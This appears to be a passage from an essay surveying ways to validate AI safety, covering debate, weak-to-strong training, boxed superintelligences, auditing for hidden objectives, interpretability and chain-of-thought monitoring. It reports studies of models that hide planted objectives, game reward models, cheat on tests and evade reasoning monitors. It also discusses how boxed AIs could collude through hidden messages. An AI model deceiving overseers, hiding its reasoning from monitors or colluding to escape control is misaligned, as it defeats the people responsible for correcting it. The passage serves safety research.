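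Two famous problems show how the translation can cause trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean code were relying on a check of something other than the written proof.

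OpenAI later announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and described this as part of another prize problem. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, a critic argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same critic complained that the committee's assessments mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in ordinary language. The critic is openly hostile to OpenAI, but the disagreement is about which statement was worth proving, and no computer can settle that.

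This is again the difference between verification and validation. Mathematicians could at least consult an official description of the prize problem, but nobody has written an official definition of "safe".

### Questioning a stronger prover

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier can check a claim by questioning a much more powerful prover, who may be lying, whereas a written proof has to contain everything needed to check it. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) illustrates the idea with a textbook example about two wallets.

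Suppose Ruth can't tell red from green, and two wallets look identical to her. Tom claims that one is red and the other green. Ruth notes which one he calls red, puts both behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks which is red. If Tom can see the colours, he will always be right. If he is bluffing, he has to guess whether she swapped them, so he has an even chance of being caught each time. His chance of getting through k rounds is

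(1/2)ᵏ

The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Ruth can therefore become almost certain that the wallets differ in color, even though she cannot see the difference. But strictly speaking, she has learned only that Tom can tell the wallets apart. If one of them has a scratch that she hasn't noticed, he could pass every round even if both wallets are red.

In 1990, the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can use interactive proofs to check the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including some that are probably far too difficult for the verifier to solve alone.

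His method translates the problem into polynomials, such as x³ − 2x + 5. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 10 can be equal for at most 10 values of x. If Tom gives Ruth the wrong polynomial and she picks x at random from a billion possibilities, the chance that it matches the right one at that x is at most 10 in a billion. A lie that affects only one case in the original problem therefore makes the polynomial wrong at almost every value of x.

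Carlson proposes that people use interactive proofs to check the first AGI, which would then use them to check its successor, and so on. To make this possible, Carlson represents an AGI's behaviour with numbers. Each basic rule or step gets its own prime number, and a sequence of steps gets the product of its primes. In one example, a robot's control system reaches the question "Is task ethical?", numbered 31, through steps numbered 2, 3 and 3. The sequence gets the number

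2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558

A verifier can easily confirm that 558 is divisible by 31, which shows that the sequence includes the ethical question. But the number doesn't show whether the robot answers that question correctly, which is the hard part. As Carlson notes, it also doesn't record the order of the steps. That is harmless when the verifier only wants to know which rules a behaviour came from, but a robot that acted first and then asked whether the action was ethical would get the same number as one that asked first.

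Carlson also suggests having the verifier choose behaviours at random for the AGI to classify as safe or unsafe. The error doesn't halve with each round as it does in the wallet game. Tom risks being caught every time Ruth shows him the wallets, whereas an AGI with one dangerous behaviour in a million can be caught only if the verifier happens to choose it. A hundred random choices have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. The 3/n bound therefore still applies unless someone finds a way to spread the dangerous behaviour out, as Shamir's polynomials spread out a lie.

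These polynomials could help with a narrower task that Carlson describes, detecting whether someone has altered an AGI's ethical rules since the original version went into secure storage. For certain simple kinds of program, a verifier can compare the two versions as polynomials and will almost certainly notice any change in what the program does. The verifier would still need to know that the original rules were good. Carlson concedes that people can't currently describe ethical rules precisely in general, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. I agree that they seem insufficient, but I'm not convinced they're necessary, since people might find evidence of safety that doesn't involve interactive proofs.

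### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that can use a human judge in place of a formal verifier. Two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns defending their own and criticising the other's. The judge decides which system gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because the other system has an incentive to expose it.

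Suppose a charity made 1,024 payments last year, and the judge has time to look at only one receipt. Debater A claims that the payments came to £5 million, and debater B disagrees. The debate could go like this:

1. A gives separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512, which must add up to £5 million.
2. B picks the half whose total B thinks is wrong.
3. A splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, and B picks again.
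4. After ten rounds, only one payment is left, and the judge compares A's figure with the receipt.

If A's original total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and so on down to a single payment. B can therefore always trace the error to a receipt that proves it. If A's total is right and A answers honestly, B will end up disputing a correct figure and lose. Either way, the judge needs to check only one of the 1,024 payments to settle the dispute.

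Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory to describe the advantage. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge could handle every problem that Shamir's verifier can. But perfect debating might require an impractical amount of computation, so an honest debater could lose only because it ran out of time.

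Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras improved on this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They considered tasks that a person could in principle do by following a long series of steps, some requiring human judgement. They designed debates in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with vastly more, and the judge examines only a small part of the work. Their results also cover AI systems whose behaviour is partly random. They still assume that the honest debater can carry out the steps, which is easy for the charity's accounts but might not be for a harder subject.

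#### When nobody can find the mistake

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way this assumption can fail, now known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that must contain a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is.

For example, suppose A claims that a very large number N is prime. B runs a standard test, which shows that N isn't prime but doesn't reveal any of its factors. A then divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. B knows this is false but can't tell which range contains a factor. If B guesses, B may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right range. If B chooses a wrong one, the judge will find no error and A will win.

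B could escape by showing the judge the standard test. But in an argument about whether a new drug is safe, or whether an AI will stay loyal for 50 years, there may be no such test. The honest debater might have excellent reasons to think the argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy that gives the debaters different jobs. The *prover* splits a claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator* states how likely each is to be true. The prover must then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

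In the example, B can now give every range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor, instead of having to find it. A could win by showing that one of these estimates is wrong, but A doesn't know where the factor is either. A dishonest debater therefore gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find itself.

The guarantee requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes to the estimates don't change the conclusion. Suppose an honest prover argues that a factory is safe because 1,000 valves all work. If the estimator gives each valve a 99.9 per cent chance of working, and valves fail independently, the chance that they all work is only about 37 per cent. The prover would have to show that each estimate was wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which may be impossible even if the factory is safe.

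An argument based on three independent shutdown systems, any one of which can prevent an accident, would be much more stable. If each fails 1 per cent of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. Doubling every failure rate raises this only to eight in a million. So the method works best when people can build a safety argument with plenty of margin, and nobody has shown that such an argument exists for the alignment of a superintelligence.

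### What happens with real judges

These theorems assume a judge who decides each small question correctly. Real judges get tired, misunderstand things and fall for good rhetoric, so researchers have also tested debate experimentally.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about long stories they weren't allowed to read. Human debaters who had read the stories argued for different answers. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either the right or the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024):

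| Judge | Accuracy without debaters | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models | 48% | 76% |

These are large improvements, but the judges mainly lacked information rather than ability. They would have done well if they had read the story, and the debaters could quote relevant passages to them. A person judging a superintelligence might have all the information and still not understand it.

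Zachary Kenton and colleagues examined this difference in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which added subjects such as mathematics and programming. Debate was consistently better than a single adviser. It was also clearly better than letting the weak model answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when they didn't. Experiments with hidden stories are therefore weak evidence that debate helps judges with problems beyond their ability, though it may still turn out to do so.

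In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one oversees another. In Mafia, for example, players try to identify hidden wrongdoers through conversation, and in Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a security hole that the other model has planted. They then estimated how performance in each game depended on a model's general ability.

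They used these estimates to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Abilities were on the Elo scale, best known from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 10 points out of 11. At a gap of 400 points between the original overseer and the final system, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
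|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the final system was stronger. One difficulty is that every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time works only about half the time. Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail, so Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game.

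These figures come from curves fitted to simple games, so I wouldn't rely on them to predict how people would do against a superintelligence. An overseer who could examine the same code for months, or hire several different overseers, might do much better than one playing a short game. The differences between games are still informative, because finding a planted security hole looks more like real validation than debating does, and the overseers were about five times less likely to succeed at it.

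### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts. Another approach is to accept that the verdicts will contain mistakes and hope that the stronger system learns what the judge meant. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define superalignment as learning from unreliable labels when a model is stronger than the experts who supply them.

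In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this at OpenAI, using a weak AI model in place of human experts. They trained the weak model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a much stronger model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do without the weak model's mistakes.

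They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 70 and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 80. A student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage confident predictions, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent. They suggest this happens because a strong model already understands the task, so the teacher only needs to show it which task to do.

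The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most relevant to alignment, and no method worked consistently in every setting. Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways their experiment might have been too easy. A future system may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's, because it will have learned so much about people. GPT-4 had also seen plenty of human-level work before the experiment, but a superhuman system may never see superhuman work.

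Those models are now several generations old, and later research has mostly clarified when the effect should occur. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved a simple result for tasks that involve predicting a number. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

where all three are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student disagrees only where the teacher's labels don't fit anything it can easily express with the concepts it already has, and the theorem assumes that the truth does fit. It also assumes that the student is trying to match the labels as closely as possible.

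A strong student model with its own aims might behave well on matters its weaker teachers understand but badly on others. Wenkai Yang and colleagues tested for this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024). They found it in a range of experiments where the models had conflicting goals, and it got worse as the gap in ability between student and teacher grew.

A more basic problem for validation is that people who used weak-to-strong training on a superintelligence could measure its performance only on questions they could answer themselves. Burns and colleagues knew that GPT-4 had recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap because they had the correct answers. Weak-to-strong training might produce an excellent system, but people would need another way to confirm that it had.

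### Superintelligences that check one another

If people can't judge the work, perhaps other superintelligences can. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes keeping several very different superintelligences in isolated "boxes", where they modify themselves until they are aligned. They can't communicate with people or directly with one another. They can only use a shared system for submitting work:

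1. A superintelligence submits a proof that it is aligned, and outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software.
2. The others independently judge whether the proof is valid, without seeing one another's verdicts.
3. Those that judge correctly gain reputation, and those that judge incorrectly lose it.
4. A superintelligence leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

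People don't judge the proofs, so something else has to determine which verdicts are correct. Negozio uses the majority view of the *consistent group*, the largest group of superintelligences that tend to agree with one another. He compares the superintelligences to students who claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. If a professor separates the students and asks which tyre was flat, honest students will agree, while liars who haven't prepared an answer probably won't.

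Two liars who each picked a tyre at random would agree a quarter of the time, and their chance of agreeing on ten such questions would be less than one in a million. But people don't choose at random. If most liars would say "front right" because it comes to mind first, two of them will often agree without talking. Negozio argues that the superintelligences could invent endless false meanings of "alignment" but share only one true one, so they can agree only on the truth. They might still agree on something false, though. He assumes that they all want to leave their boxes, so each might independently decide to approve proofs from systems sympathetic to AI freedom. They might also have learned the same mistakes from the same human writing, in which case they would agree because they shared a blind spot, like the two laboratories' tests.

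Negozio acknowledges that he does not explain how to make superintelligences different enough or how to build the boxes. Building the boxes is harder than it might seem, as OpenAI found with its supposedly isolated agents in July 2026. To prevent hidden messages, his protocol terminates any superintelligence that sends one and gives an enormous reward to any that reports one. He argues that an undetected message does no harm because nobody has received it. But the intended recipient could detect the message and decide not to report it, if working with the sender was worth more to it than the reward.

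An optional extra step would run several separate groups at once. When each group has a candidate for release, the candidates examine one another's records, and a single aligned candidate could expose all the others. This is an improvement because one honest candidate is more likely than a whole honest group. But it still requires at least one honest candidate, and people would have no independent way to tell whether they had one.

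The protocol also relies on Negozio's conjecture that the opinions of intelligent agents converge on the truth as the agents become more intelligent. If "alignment" has several valid meanings, he would accept a proof for any of them, so people could release a system aligned in a sense that most of them would reject. If full alignment is impossible, the protocol runs forever without releasing a system, which would at least be safe.

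### AI systems that look for failures

AI systems can also help without replacing human judges entirely. In 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher that could do much of the work of aligning more powerful systems. Before relying on such a researcher, developers have to find out how good it is, most obviously by checking whether it finds failures they already know about.

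Software engineers can estimate how many unknown faults remain by planting known ones. Suppose developers plant 20 faults in a model, and an automated researcher finds 18 of them along with 45 that nobody planted. It has found 90 per cent of the planted faults. If it is equally good at finding the unplanted ones, there were about 50 of those, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that unplanted faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but developers can plant only familiar kinds, such as flattering users or revealing a password in response to a secret phrase. If the researcher found all 20 planted faults, the estimate of how many faults remained would be zero, even if the researcher had no chance of noticing the most serious fault.

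A harder test would keep one category of failure out of everything the automated researcher learned from. If it had never encountered flattery as a fault but still noticed that a model praised bad poems whenever the poet seemed upset, developers would have some evidence that it could recognise new kinds of failure. They would need to repeat the test with many categories, since success with flattery doesn't imply success with sabotage. Even then, they would be testing it only on failures that people had already recognised.

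A new kind of failure can be much easier to check than to discover. If an automated researcher claims that a model inserts security holes into code written on Fridays, engineers can ask the model for code on a Friday and inspect it. They don't have to trust the researcher, and its findings are useful even if it finds only a few of the failures. A report that it found no failures is much less useful because it is harder to check.

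Some outcomes would be hard to recognise as failures even with a demonstration. Suppose a system gives such good advice that people gradually stop making important decisions for themselves. An automated researcher might report this as a serious failure, while the system's users might reply that they have never been happier. The researcher could describe the change accurately and predict its effects, but people would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

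## Evidence from inside the system

Two systems can pass the same tests for different reasons. Suppose two programs work out the day of the week for any date. One follows the full calendar rule, under which a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The other treats every fourth year as a leap year. They agree on every date from 1901 to 2099, so testing them on those dates can't reveal the difference, but the second will give wrong answers in 2100. A programmer could quickly find the difference by reading the code.

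An AI model might be honest because training gave it a general tendency to tell the truth, or it might tell the truth only when someone could check. If developers could read the model's workings like code, they could tell which was true without waiting for a situation where the two would lead to different behavior. But a neural network consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability is the study of what those numbers do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that networks with similar training and performance may still have learned significantly different numbers.

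### What the methods measure

When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. Each feature tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. If one is active mainly in passages about regulation, researchers might label it "regulation". The label is a hypothesis based on the passages they examined, and the feature may also be active in passages they didn't examine.

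A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a statement the model is reading is true. If a probe is right about 95 per cent of new statements, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth in those statements. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something other than truth, such as whether a statement is well known.

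Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and checking the output. If weakening one pattern makes the model lie more, that pattern affects lying in the situations they tried. If weakening it has no effect, the model may have another way of producing the same behaviour. Changing activations can also create behaviour instead of revealing it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) pushed models' activations towards honesty, and the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

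A finding from any of these methods can give developers good reason to investigate further. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because researchers can recognise only concepts they have thought of or happen to notice.

### Looking for planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditors use such tools by giving them a model with a known fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

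Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but the three teams' success can't be attributed to interpretability alone, because they could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents.

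People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had an extra tool as well. It finished with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right:

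| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Start many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Tools that do examine them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse on the models most strongly trained not to confess.

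The agent also missed faults when it had the right clue. Some models cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and didn't discover the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a more capable agent might do better with the same clues.

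Suppose inspectors think a system has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault, and their audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58 per cent of such faults and finds none in this system, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. At 22.2 per cent, the average success rate for the hardest models in the benchmark, it falls only to about 8 per cent. A real audit might be less informative still, because the agent in the benchmark began with the information that there was something to find and didn't have to identify which of its ten guesses was right.

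Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with a narrow extra round of training, and earlier research suggests that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops during the main training may be spread more widely.

Planting a bias in a model can also leave clues. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this until it used the tool that made the model write users' messages. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, reflecting its training examples. A model that had picked up a bias gradually from millions of varied conversations might not produce such a clue.

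### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations, h, would affect the activations in the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts and over the current and later positions in each:

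J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h

Multiplying a layer's activations by J approximates what the remaining layers would usually do with them. The lens turns the result into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, now or later.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent in the list. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, the model answered "rugby". This is better evidence than a probe could provide, because the swap changed the model's answer.

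They also divided the model's representation of each concept into a part the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, even though the remainder made up about 93 per cent of the representation.

The lens can help auditors. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed the words "reward" and "bias". During some alignment tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these concepts could expose bad behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This gives testers a partial answer to evaluation awareness, at least when the lens can detect it.

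But the part of a model's activity that the lens can read never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that match a single token (a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary), so it might show "trick" but has no entry for "cooperate until the audit is over".

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why the unread part matters. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied a suitable adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. It appeared only when they asked the model to name the part of speech, though the model had used the grammatical information both times. If a habit of misleading people worked as automatically as grammar, auditors might see nothing suspicious in the lens while the model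 misled someone.

### Reading written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *chain of thought* is much easier to read than activations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers monitor it, usually with another AI. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

They gave two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. The first is that a model may need to write its reasoning down. Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so any long enough series of steps has to go through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The second is that models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to. For example, models about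 to exploit a fault in their training have written "Let's hack".

A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence of what it is planning when it needs to write to do the task than when it writes out of habit. A habit could disappear if the model had a reason to hide its plans. Suppose a cyberattack takes more planning than a model can do silently, and people can understand everything it writes. If its reasoning never mentions an attack, it probably isn't planning one. Korbak and colleagues say that when a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, monitoring may catch some misbehaviour but isn't strong evidence of safety by itself. They also warn that developers could make the text less informative by rewarding reasoning that looks good, or by adopting designs that reason in activations instead of words.

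A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer) instead. But a text could do well on both and still give a plausible reason in place of the real one.

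In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning. Astra tended to write less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes wrote nothing. In one set of health questions, OpenAI found that a patient's opinion had shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning offered a justification that seemed independent of it. Other tests compared the two models directly:

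| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it could solve without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of its reasoning caught, after instructions to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

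The first row matters because a model that can control what it writes may be able to hide what it is doing. In one example, Astra had instructions to think about anything except the question. It wrote about a mug in a sunlit room and still gave the right answer.

The second row, from the UK AI Security Institute, measures how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing which dangerous things models can do this way, since a monitor that sees only written reasoning would have nothing to read.

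OpenAI also found limits to Astra's ability to evade monitors. When Astra had to secretly solve maths problems that were too hard to solve without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. Most of the evasion happened because OpenAI had asked for it, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But in one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote less, and the monitor missed some attacks, although it had caught all of them when Astra wasn't warned.

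If the current decline in monitorability continues, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for audits that don't rely on written reasoning.

Outside researchers also worried about Astra's design. According to Fortune (2026), it uses a "looped" transformer, which can pass information through the same layers more than once before writing anything. OpenAI is fairly sure that this didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied to one of its leaders that others might go further even if the company doesn't. Korbak and colleagues' argument from need depends on a limit that companies can choose to remove.

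### Turning explanations into guarantees

Some researchers hope to prove things about a model by using an explanation of how it works. Gross and colleagues tried this with 151 transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer and about 8,300 parameters, fewer than the aircraft networks that Reluplex analysed. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a model is by trying them all.

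Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models find the answer. A model gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to most. They used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy with far less calculation:

| Method of proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
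| Treat the model's main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how each part works | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is incomplete. Each part of the model also has small effects that look like noise. A proof has to assume that these effects combine in the worst possible way, even if they nearly always cancel out in practice. The worst case can grow quickly with the number of parts, until the guarantee is worthless, which makes the method hard to extend to a frontier model. For now, the proofs may be more useful for grading explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, because a more accurate explanation should allow a shorter proof or a better guarantee.

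Estimating the chance of a bad output is less ambitious than proving it can't happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating output probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method to run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually never produce the output.

One way to estimate the probability of a particular output is to search for inputs that make it likely, then correct for having chosen them deliberately. Another is to estimate the probability from the model's activations, without having to see the output. In a more sophisticated version of this second method, researchers record the activations for many ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. They assume that the parts vary independently, so any first part could occur with any second part.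 With 65,536 records, this gives about four billion combinations, and the researchers calculate how many would produce the output.

A lift engineer who had never seen a cable snap could do something similar. With 1,000 measurements of load and 1,000 of cable strength, the engineer could estimate the chance of a break by checking how many of the million possible pairs would cause one. But the estimate would be too low if the heaviest loads tended to occur when the cable was weakest.

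Wu and Hilton found that searching for inputs that produce a rare output and estimating its probability from the model's activations both beat ordinary sampling, and that searching generally worked better. But a search has to find such an input, which could be practically impossible if the trigger was a long password. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches for the rarest outputs often find nothing and so give an estimate of zero, while estimates from activations tend to be too high.

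Wu and Hilton's largest model had four layers, compared with 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and each output they studied was a single token. The most dangerous things an AI could do would take many steps, and nobody can yet describe them all precisely enough to calculate their probability.

### Whether inspection can rule out deception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was hopeful about inspecting the inside of AI models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

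Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that researchers who find no deception in a model can't conclude that it isn't deceptive, because their methods make too many errors and leave too much of the model unexplained. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several.

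These views are closer than they seem, because a scan could find most problems and still miss a well-hidden one. Research since then gives some support to both. The Jacobian lens revealed intentions that models hadn't written down, as Amodei hoped, but it reads only a small part of what happens inside them. In AuditBench, the best tool, which didn't use the models' internals, missed 42 per cent of the planted behaviours. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest developer could give some kinds of model a backdoor that no feasible inspection would find.

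Amodei's scan would be very useful to a developer, who can fix each fault it finds and scan again. But an inspector certifying a gold-standard AGI has to judge what faults the scan missed, and Nanda has the stronger case on that question.

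## What a full case for deployment would have to show

An inspector deciding whether to approve a superintelligence might receive proofs about parts of it, long test records, expert reviews and an audit of its internals. Someone would still have to explain why this evidence justified releasing the system. Engineers in other industries call that explanation a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

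"Acceptably safe" is a much lower standard than "maximally validated". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. In its 2024 safety case sketches, Anthropic thought it was probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. A safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

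What a case must show also depends on the system's scope and how long it will be used. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes the same top-level claim for every case, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its lifecycle. A hospital scheduler has a defined scope and will eventually be replaced. Turner's system would work on anything that affects people, forever, so a case for it would have to cover far more.

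### Claims, evidence and doubts

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest ones. For example, the claim that a test was sound might depend on the claims that the testers could recognise a wrong answer, followed a good procedure, and tested the same software that customers will use.

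These three claims don't guarantee that the test was sound, because something else could have gone wrong. For example, the system might have recognised that it was being tested. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the case to include a fourth claim, backed by its own evidence, that the list of possible problems is complete. If nobody can supply that evidence, readers can at least see that it is missing.

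They also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true with the chance of seeing it if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

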